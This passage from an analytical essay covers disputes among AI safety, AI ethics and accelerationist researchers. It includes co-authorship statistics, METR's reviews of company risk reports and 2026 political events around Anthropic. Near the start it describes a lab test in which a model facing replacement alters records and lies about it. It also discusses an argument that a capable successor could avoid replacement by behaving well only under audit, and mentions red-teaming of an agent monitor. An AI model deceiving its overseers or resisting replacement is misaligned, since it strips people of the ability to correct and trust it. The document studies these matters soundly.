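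The second group tests the underlying model in a laboratory. It tells the model that managers plan to replace it, gives it a chance to alter the records they will rely on, and asks it afterwards what it did. In 60 of 500 runs, the model alters the records and denies it. This establishes that the model can deceive people and does so 12 per cent of the time in that situation. The result does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary office, or whether anything like a stable aim lies behind it. Even if the model behaved the same outside the laboratory, finding no deception in 500 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 cases a day in a product used a million times a day.

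The third group offers an argument that a far more capable successor with goals of its own would have a reason to avoid replacement, and could recognise audits and tests and behave well during them. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, and anyone can check the reasoning without access to the model. But the argument alone doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such a system.

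AI safety researchers tend to discount the audit, even when they accept its result, because they expect the company to fix this fault and the dangerous systems to be quite different. But if a company can't get its product to treat two names alike, that is some useful evidence about how well it controls its models.

AI ethics researchers tend to discount the argument for existential risk. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk and urged people to focus on how societies build AI into their institutions instead of on the worst possible outcome. Their criticism has some force because it is hard to say what observation today would count against the argument. Still, if the argument is right, an audit of the successor system would come too late.

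Accelerationists have the most reason to discount laboratory tests, because these produce the kind of findings that legislators quote. Nobody has surveyed them on this, but Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was fear-mongering suggests this attitude. There is also a respectable case for caution about the tests. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful experimenters read too much into the animals' behavior. Those researchers take the risk seriously and want better experiments. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues against testing a model in isolation, on the grounds that the model's values take shape in use, among people and institutions. Accelerationists can hardly reject arguments about future systems as well, because they make such an argument themselves when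 they promise abundance.

Each kind of evidence can cover part of what another misses. For example, Bo and colleagues' list of methods for studying extinction includes interviewing teams that have deployed powerful systems and recording any worrying behaviour. The interviews would add evidence from real use on a danger that safety researchers mostly study through tests and arguments.

### Who checks the companies

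Only the companies can run many of these tests on the newest models, and outsiders often learn just what the companies choose to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. Researchers who expected a refusal might never start a project. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI will be had to clear "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

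This kind of selection can mislead readers even if every paper is honest. For example, a company might test a safeguard ten times and get five successes and five failures. If it publishes all the successes but only one of the failures, the safeguard will appear to work five times out of six.

The distrust is mutual. One of Bo's interviewees, who manages policy at a non-profit, thought it "very problematic" that people assume the companies' scientists must know best. Another suspected that the AI safety community was prejudiced against universities, because so much of the research it admires came from elsewhere.

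Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, but they depend on the companies for access. The best known is METR. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and that it has hired people from funding and recruiting organisations close to effective altruism. In a 2025 pilot by METR, Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and supplied further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review changed during the process.

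The arrangement continued in March 2026 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might work against its users. METR again read the unredacted version. It judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places, and it commented on the redactions. Other readers can check METR's reasoning about the published parts, but they have to rely on its judgement of whether the redacted material matters. METR was also assessing a case that Anthropic had built, which is a narrower job than designing an investigation.

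A second review that spring, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but wanted Anthropic's staff surveys to be larger and better worded. METR also considered what it would think if, like everyone else, it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

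METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the exercise to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no control over the text. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is helpful, but readers have to take it on trust.

METR has published unwelcome findings despite depending on AI companies for access. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and had found new weaknesses in it. But an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to choose its words carefully, and outsiders can't see any criticism it decides to leave out.

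METR's reports are least persuasive to the critics who most need convincing, those who distrust the AI safety community as well as the companies. These critics will see METR as an evaluator from the same circles, and under the mistrust model they would learn little from its reports. Giving the same access to a team of AI ethics researchers might persuade them, and it would also improve the checking. If two evaluators each miss a serious fault one time in five, both will miss it one time in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but one time in five if they have the same blind spots.

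## 2025 and 2026: the split is measured in published research

AI companies could find evaluators with different blind spots more easily if AI safety and AI ethics researchers often worked together, but people in both fields had long said that they seldom do. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller made the first large count of who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to judge how papers in each field treat the other. Both pairs found a gap, though its size depends heavily on what it is compared with.

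### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language technology, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but they also matched about half of the papers that didn't belong. Roytburg and Miller then used a language model to read each title and abstract and discard papers mainly about something else. Two people who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

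That left 6,442 papers. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959), and as mixed if it matched both (609). Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, using the keywords in all their papers, and left out anyone with only one paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

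Roytburg and Miller counted two authors as linked if they had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 per cent of links joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. They also examined the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety author to an ethics author. Of these chains, 58.0 per cent ran through the top 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, and 88.1 per cent ran through the top 5 per cent. (Their abstract refers to 5 per cent of papers, but their results count authors.) They concluded that the connection between the two fields depends on a few bridge authors and could easily be lost.

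### Comparing the network with chance

Some links would join members of the same group even if nobody cared about the difference. With mixed authors left out, 55.1 per cent of the authors work on safety and 44.9 per cent on ethics, so random pairing gives

0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 50.5 per cent

A reported 83.1 per cent of links stay within one field, far above the roughly 50 per cent that chance would produce.

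However, some of this excess is automatic, because authors are labelled by their papers and co-authors share papers. Suppose two people have written three papers each, one of them together, and a coin toss decided which of the two fields each paper belongs to. Each person is labelled with the field of most of their papers. The joint paper counts towards both labels, so the labels will match 62.5 per cent of the time, even though neither person prefers colleagues from one field. Roytburg and Miller tested for chance by shuffling the labels among the authors, which removes this automatic agreement and so sets the baseline too low.

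Under the strictest reading of Roytburg and Miller's definitions, homophily would have to be 100 per cent, because a person whose papers match only safety keywords can't have written a paper with a person whose papers match only ethics keywords. Presumably they assigned some mixed authors to the nearer field when they calculated the 83.1 per cent, but they don't explain the rule. They have published their code, so somebody could check.

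The study's second network largely avoids this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and labels each paper by its own keywords. In this network, 71.2 per cent of links join papers from the same field, compared with a little over 50 per cent expected by chance. So people who have written about one subject tend to write about it again. This is probably the study's soundest evidence of separation, though it is less striking than the headline figure.

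The mixed authors also complicate the picture of two camps, since they make up 51 per cent of the author network. If authors with two papers had drawn both at random from the collection, about 59 per cent of them would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. The actual share is lower, so researchers do specialise, but the largest group in the network still has some connection to both fields. How real that connection is depends on the keywords, because a single phrase can make an author mixed. "AI transparency" is on the safety list, and it contains "transparency", which is on the ethics list.

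Chance accounts for most of the finding about bridge authors. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network unchanged but assigned the labels at random, 52.9 per cent of the shortest chains still ran through the top 1 per cent of authors, and 86.4 per cent through the top 5 per cent. A few people with very many co-authors connect almost everyone in this network, so any two groups in it would depend on them. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the top 1 per cent's share falls to zero once they remove 100 well-connected authors. The same happens with random labels, as one would expect, because the top 1 per cent contains fewer than 50 people.

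They also measured what share of author pairs a chain of a given length could connect:

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of authors from different fields are within five steps of each other, well below the 21.5 per cent they got with shuffled labels. But two ethics authors are even less likely to be that close, so a barrier between the fields can't be the only reason the figure is low. The shuffled figure is probably high because shuffling gives specialists' labels to some authors who work in both fields, and they tend to have more connections. Within three steps, though, two authors from different fields are less likely to be connected than two authors from either field alone. By seven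 steps the difference is small enough to be chance.

The data support the claim that researchers specialise and that close collaboration between safety and ethics is uncommon. They give much weaker support to the claims that the two fields are far apart in the wider network or that their connection depends on a handful of people. It is also unclear whether this much specialisation is unusual, because Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with another pair of subjects, such as robotics and translation, whose specialists may be just as separate without any dispute between them.

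The study's definition of "safety" is also broader than the AI safety community. The keywords include "distributional shift" and "adversarial testing", so someone who makes image classifiers more reliable counts as a safety researcher, regardless of their views on extinction. The count covers only conference papers, so it misses the forums and preprints where many people in the AI safety community publish first.

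### Collaboration within AI safety

A smaller map shows how employers affect collaboration inside AI safety. Social science doctoral students chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners seem to regard as the field's canon, and mapped co-authorship among the 1,815 people who wrote them. Over 95 per cent of the authors belong to one connected network. Fewer than 10 per cent have had more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60 per cent of the quarter of authors who do most to connect the rest. Most of those with more than one affiliation had moved between universities, companies and non-profits in mid-career.

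Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions, but their staff wrote mainly with one another, and elite universities were more central. This suggests that an employer can limit whom a researcher works with, even when colleagues elsewhere share the researcher's worries, and that people take their connections with them when they change jobs.

The map depends heavily on which 200 papers the students chose. They drew partly on LessWrong's selection of its best posts and on well-known researchers' reading lists, which would favour people already prominent. One reader pointed out that the MATS training programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows in such programmes often work with mentors from elsewhere and may give their university as their affiliation, so the universities may look more central than they are. The students asked readers for corrections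 and plan to compare the results with a larger collection.

### What each field writes about the other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,550 papers, because where researchers work and whom they have met don't show whether they engage with each other's ideas. The 1,770 ethics papers are all those from FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and research groups, and some individual researchers.

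A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
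| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

One confrontational ethics paper argued that worries about losing control of AI assume that the technology works, when many systems in use do not. In one example of coexistence, members of the public helped decide how a language model should behave. The project combined methods from both fields but did not discuss the safety community's main concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone's attempt to break down the near-term/long-term distinction is an example of bridging.

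Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on the fairness of a job applicant ranking gets the lowest engagement score if it doesn't mention AI safety, though such a paper usually has no reason to. The figure shows that most research is narrow, as it is in most sciences.

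The ethics field's conferences are also small. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and only 2.5 per cent came from the three devoted to ethics and society. A safety researcher who reads papers from the big machine-learning conferences will seldom come across work from the ethics conferences by accident.

Among papers that mention the other field (25 per cent of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers), 5.5 per cent of the ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression that the ethics side attacks more often. But there were only 26 confrontational papers in ethics and 6 in safety, and the choice of sources may explain part of the difference. FAccT and AIES publish critical essays, while safety researchers argue largely on blogs and forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out.

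The scores are somewhat unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves and compared their ratings with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is fairly weak agreement. Where the ratings differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings if they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised ratings were no longer independent of the model's.

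The checked sample contained all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of those it had classed as disengaged. Even if those 100 had contained no mistakes, up to about 3 per cent of the unchecked papers could still be in the wrong mode. That would be roughly 100 papers, compared with 163 in the final count for the rare modes. The true share could therefore be more than one and a half times the reported 4.6 per cent, though engagement would still be rare.

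In the confrontational papers, people disagreed more about how capable AI can become than about moral values. One ethics paper dismissed "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". If capability is the main issue, new evidence about it could settle some of the dispute, although the forecasting projects give little reason to expect a quick resolution. Other confrontational papers repeated the distraction argument, which such evidence would not settle.

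### Separate and shared topics

Some subjects appear almost entirely in one field. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, only ethics researchers wrote much about racial disparity, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, or how people can challenge automated decisions. Only safety researchers wrote much about catastrophic risk, self-improving agents, or models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. The methods also differ. Safety papers almost never describe involving affected people in a system's design, and most mechanistic interpretability methods are absent from ethics papers.

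These boundaries are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something) both as exclusive to AI safety and as a method the fields share.

Several subjects do appear in both fields, usually with different aims:

| Subject | Typical aim in AI ethics | Typical aim in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's output | Let people understand and contest a decision | Let developers monitor and control the model |
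| Benchmarks | Measure whether outcomes are fair | Measure robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities |
| Training data | Trace its origin and who has rights over it | Learn what the model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Conditions that change after training | Keep decisions fair | Keep performance reliable |
| Openly released models | Decide who is accountable | Prevent misuse |

The two fields engage with each other most often on human values. About 31 per cent of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI should follow, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. Learning rewards from people's preferences was also a much more common topic in papers that engaged with the other field. These included the confrontational papers, whose authors doubted that anyone could combine conflicting values into a single target.

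The two fields rarely engage with each other on engineering. About 20 per cent of disengaged papers were about making models robust, for instance against deliberate attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones were. Papers that engaged with the other field were also more likely than the rest to mention discrimination as a danger and less likely to offer a method for reducing it, although these differences could be due to chance. People who write about both fields tend to focus on values and governance, while those who build the tools mostly don't engage with the other field.

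Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for subjects on which more joint work would be useful. One is whether tests measure what researchers say they measure, which about three-quarters of the engaged papers in each field touched on. Another is public oversight. Auditing and incident reporting came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but in only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics, which is odd because audits are a speciality of AI ethics. Ethics researchers who study audits may see no need to discuss AI safety in that work.

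The rarest of the 15 themes identified was the collective safety of many AI systems, which appeared in only six papers. Systems that are safe individually may still collude, fail to coordinate or make the same mistake at once. In an invented example, ten banks each use AI to screen loans, and each system wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good applicants. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten banks use the same model, it could be as high as one in twenty. An audit of any single bank would show the same 5 per cent in both cases. Ethics researchers would see people shut out of borrowing and safety researchers would see a failure with a common cause, but both would need much the same data to study it.

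The figure of six covers only the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. Safety researchers write about multiple agents fairly often. In the full collection, 66 safety papers dealt with conflicting goals between agents and 66 with failures to coordinate. But safety researchers neglect the connection with what ethics researchers know about who gets hurt. Another language model coded these themes, and nobody checked its coding against independent human judgement, so the smallest counts could easily be off by a few papers.

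### No measure of accelerationists or of motives

None of these studies, including the two large comparisons and the 200-paper map, has a separate category for accelerationists, whose best-known arguments appeared in manifestos, blog posts and company announcements rather than conference papers. A paper on how fast automation could raise output would probably not be classified as either safety or ethics. The published numbers therefore measure the split between safety and ethics but not the split over acceleration, which has had the most influence on American policy.

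These findings also don't show that ideology caused the division they describe. Nobody asked the authors what they believed. A philosopher and an engineer may never write together because they trained in different departments, read different journals and answer to different bosses, or because funders pushed them apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that money, lobbying and geopolitics could be the main causes of confrontation, and they ask whether differences between the disciplines explain some of the tension.

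Timing could help separate these explanations. If the public quarrels of 2023 drove researchers apart, the share of links that cross between the fields should have fallen afterwards, compared with chance. If the share was already as low in 2020, training and conferences are better explanations. Roytburg and Miller have papers for every year from 2020 to 2025, but their main figures combine all six years. A year-by-year comparison would have to allow for the growth of safety research. By one count, safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, so many authors must be newcomers who had no part in the old quarrels.

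The best evidence so far on how the split has changed over time suggests that it is not deepening. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of AI safety and AI ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. They warn that researchers' current use of AI to help them write may be making their papers sound the same.

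### Is separation bad for research?

Roytburg and Miller treat the gap as a problem and recommend joint conference tracks, mixed review panels, and benchmarks that test both fairness and resistance to attack. But if everyone works together, the community may also agree too soon.

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-rays or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist sensibly uses them. But only building models would have worked for this molecule, so the chemists still have not found its structure.

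To study such cases, Kitcher wrote the chance that an approach succeeds with *n* researchers as

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* sets how quickly extra people help. If *k* = ln 2, each new researcher closes half of the remaining distance to *p*, and the formula becomes *p*(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Suppose ten researchers can choose between one approach with *p* = 0.6 and another with *p* = 0.4. If all ten choose the better one, the chance of success is 0.599, and the last few of them add almost nothing. If six work on the first and four on the second, the chances are 0.591 and 0.375. When the two outcomes are independent and either success is enough, the chance that at least one works is

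1 − (1 − 0.591)(1 − 0.375) ≈ 0.744

So moving four people to the worse approach improves the community's prospects considerably. (Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two approaches could not both succeed, in which case the chances would simply add up to 0.966.)

Researchers don't have to be selfless to divide themselves up in this way. Suppose everyone who chose a successful approach has an equal chance of winning a prize. When six people choose one approach and four the other, each person in the larger group has a 9.8 per cent chance of winning and each person in the smaller group 9.4 per cent. Anyone who switched would do worse, so the division is stable. Kitcher thought that personal loyalty and devotion to political causes might have the same useful effect. Geology was lucky that a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, stubbornly kept developing the theory that continents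 moved in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had seemingly strong arguments that they could not.

A schism could therefore help research by keeping people on an approach that most of their colleagues have abandoned. It may also help that people leave together. One person who switches to an approach that needs many researchers achieves little, but Kitcher noted that a laboratory director who brings a whole group along can make the switch worthwhile. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with nearly a dozen colleagues, enough to start an agenda that one of them could hardly have pursued alone.

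The model assumes that everyone will recognise a correct answer when somebody finds one, and that researchers know roughly what each approach's chances of success are and how many people are working on it. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave, according to Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. In AI risk, people disagree about the chances, and some companies and institutes keep their work private. The requirement for a recognisable answer is probably the hardest to meet. If one group solves a problem and the other doesn't trust the result, the community has put effort into two approaches and gets the benefit of one at best.

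The calculation also changes if both projects have to succeed:

| Researchers on each project | Either success is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.599 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.744 | 0.221 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.744 | 0.225 |

When both projects must succeed, researchers have to divide the work, and the two results must also fit together. Suppose that groups working apart have a 50 per cent chance of producing results that fit. With six researchers on one project and four on the other, the overall chance of success falls to about 11 per cent. If one person from each group works on coordination instead, and this raises the chance of a fit to 90 per cent, the overall chance is about 18 per cent. When either project's success is enough, moving the same two people to coordination lowers the overall chance from 74.4 to 72.8 per cent.

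Some of the field's divisions resemble a case in which it is enough for either side to succeed. MIRI's mathematical theory and Anthropic's experiments on large models were at one time rival ways of making advanced AI safe, and both were worth pursuing even if their researchers thought little of each other. AI safety and AI ethics are more like a case in which both sides must succeed, because a model is unacceptable if it can escape human control or if it discriminates.

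Separate teams can still do most of that work, as long as some people check whether one team's solution undermines the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic had biased them against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a system's learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

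## 2026: elections, a stock offering and alliances across the old camps

In November 2026, members of all three communities, some of whom had spent years attacking one another, signed the same statement against Anthropic. The company had counted AI safety researchers among its closest allies for most of its existence, but they fell out in less than a year. Signing a statement takes far less time than writing a joint paper, which takes months or years.

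### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy used to commit the company to stop building its models if it came to believe that their abilities had outrun its control over them. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes this promise in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 no longer commits it to pausing unilaterally.

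The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone falls behind and does little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety objected in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that looser commitments speed up development, and that faster development then becomes a reason to loosen the commitments again.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current harms, such as a chatbot's ordinary errors. In her view, Anthropic had given up only a "veneer of safety". Critics from both communities disliked the decision, but they disagreed about whether the old promise had been worth much.

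### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In June Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development. This is consistent with the February change if a pause achieves little unless all companies join it.

Two open letters followed in July. One supported open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In the other, employees of AI companies asked for ways to pace development. A late-July copy of the second letter has 1,134 signatures, 533 of them (47 per cent) from Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan among the more than 1,000 AI workers who wanted an international effort to develop such mechanisms. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive supports, so the 533 signatures are better evidence of Anthropic's official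 position than of dissent within the company. The aims of the two letters partly conflict, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. He had previously worked at OpenAI. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. Coxon told City AM that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". The consumer group Public Citizen took up his case and pointed out that he was not the first researcher to leave the industry over safety.

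Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, an alignment research lead at Anthropic, partly agreed with him. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment. He considered today's models low risk but worried about later systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He also had a longer period in mind than Coxon, who had warned about the end of the 2020s. They seem to disagree more about whether a worried researcher should stay at Anthropic than about the danger.

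Coxon left alone, and he left the industry instead of founding a stricter company, so his departure wasn't a schism. But critics now say that Anthropic has betrayed its founding principles, which is what Anthropic's founders had said about OpenAI six years earlier. This resembles the pattern Niebuhr described, though he expected it to take about a generation.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to argue the case in a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc,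 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. They thought the draft made a dangerous model harder to stop. It also set no standards for the independent evaluators of the models, so anybody could register as one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

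The word "imminent" matters for research as well as for law. The Commerce Department would need evidence that a court accepts. A record of real incidents might be enough. An argument about what a more capable successor would do probably wouldn't be, and a laboratory test in which a model deceives its testers might also fail, because the company could reply that the situation was artificial. The draft would therefore have given most weight to records of real incidents, which are the last kind of evidence to become available.

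Anthropic told lawmakers that its draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said the draft turned ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legal text, and that some newer ideas, such as Amodei's proposals on pacing, were not yet ready for that. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept, so the missing ideas mattered more than the imprecise wording.

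### Money and votes in the midterm elections

The accelerationists at first seemed to have the advantage in the campaign for Congress. In 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway had put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC that aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the super PAC had reported no new donations for a quarter, and funds that favoured safety rules had become a major source of campaign money.

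Totals for the same camp can differ because people count different things. The $100 million is what Leading the Future started with, not what it spent on races, so comparing it with the other side's reported spending would be meaningless. The group could still spend what it already had in a quarter when it received no donations. Filings also appear some time after money is raised. A related fund, Building the Future, reported no donations up to the end of September but soon afterwards spent $400,000 on one candidate in South Carolina, so it had presumably raised money that did not yet appear in any filing.

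Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Voters also approved more than 30 local and state measures restricting data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor after promising an immediate halt to new data centres. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) interprets the result as partly a rejection of the administration's accelerationism. He discloses in the article that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

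How much AI moved votes is another matter, and the polls appear to contradict each other:

| What pollsters asked | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
| Most important issue for your vote, in your own words (New York Times/Siena) | under 0.5% |
| The same question in battleground states | under 1% |
| Most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% |
| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% |

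The last question lets voters name many major factors, and it also includes data centres, which people may dislike because of their electricity bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that even more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The small numbers set a rough limit on how far single-issue voters could have shifted the result. If half a per cent of all voters had switched from Republicans to Democrats over AI, the gap between the parties would have moved by one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close race but not to explain a landslide.

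Campaigns evidently thought AI was worth spending money on. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", warning that AI might cause human extinction. They concluded that AI played a small but meaningful part in the elections, mostly by feeding worries about corruption, jobs and bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, repeated after the vote that AI had not decided most races. Neither article exaggerates AI's importance, although both appeared in Transformer, whose writers had some reason to do so because its main funder is also the main funder of AI safety.

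Tomorrow Together, a fund that backs candidates who support regulation, won all six races in which it spent money. This record alone doesn't show that the spending helped, because funds can choose likely winners. If each candidate already had a 90 per cent chance of winning and the races were independent, all six would win 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶) even if the spending had no effect. A clean sweep is more likely still when results are correlated, as they are in a landslide.

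### Who is closer to the public now?

In 2025 and 2026 the American government and public moved apart on AI. Accelerationists still had friends in the White House after the election, but their distance from voters had become obvious. Even a super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term bans that might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Such bans could limit the supply of computing power, which accelerationists most want to increase.

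The AI safety community moved the other way. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, antagonism fell, since a campaign advertisement could now warn of extinction without an apology. Difference fell less, because most voters who wanted limits on AI were thinking about their bills, their jobs and politicians who serve the wealthy, and few ranked AI as their top issue. These voters support some of the community's policies, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

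Those reasons are closer to AI ethics. "Stochastic Parrots" raised concerns in 2021 about the environmental harm from large models and about who bears it, and ethics researchers had criticised the industry's power for years before either party ran against data centres. Yet safety groups, which have more money for campaigns, seem to have been more visible in an election about themes from AI ethics. But the new majority may not last as an alliance. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect Democrats to divide over AI because very different kinds of Democrats won.

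Anthropic faced criticism both for worrying too much about AI and for worrying too little. In October it warned prospective shareholders of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. At about the same time Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked why a company that thinks its technology could be catastrophic was planning a record stock offering.

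### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its central sentence is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Anybody with an email address could sign, so the total matters less than the range of names:

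| Signer | Earlier position or work |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | Governments should halt progress towards AI smarter than people |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of e/acc | Development should go faster, with few restrictions |
| Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL argument | Engineers should build systems for defined tasks, not AGI |
| Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence | Outsiders should test AI systems for bias and other harms |
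| Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face | Runs a company whose business is sharing open models |

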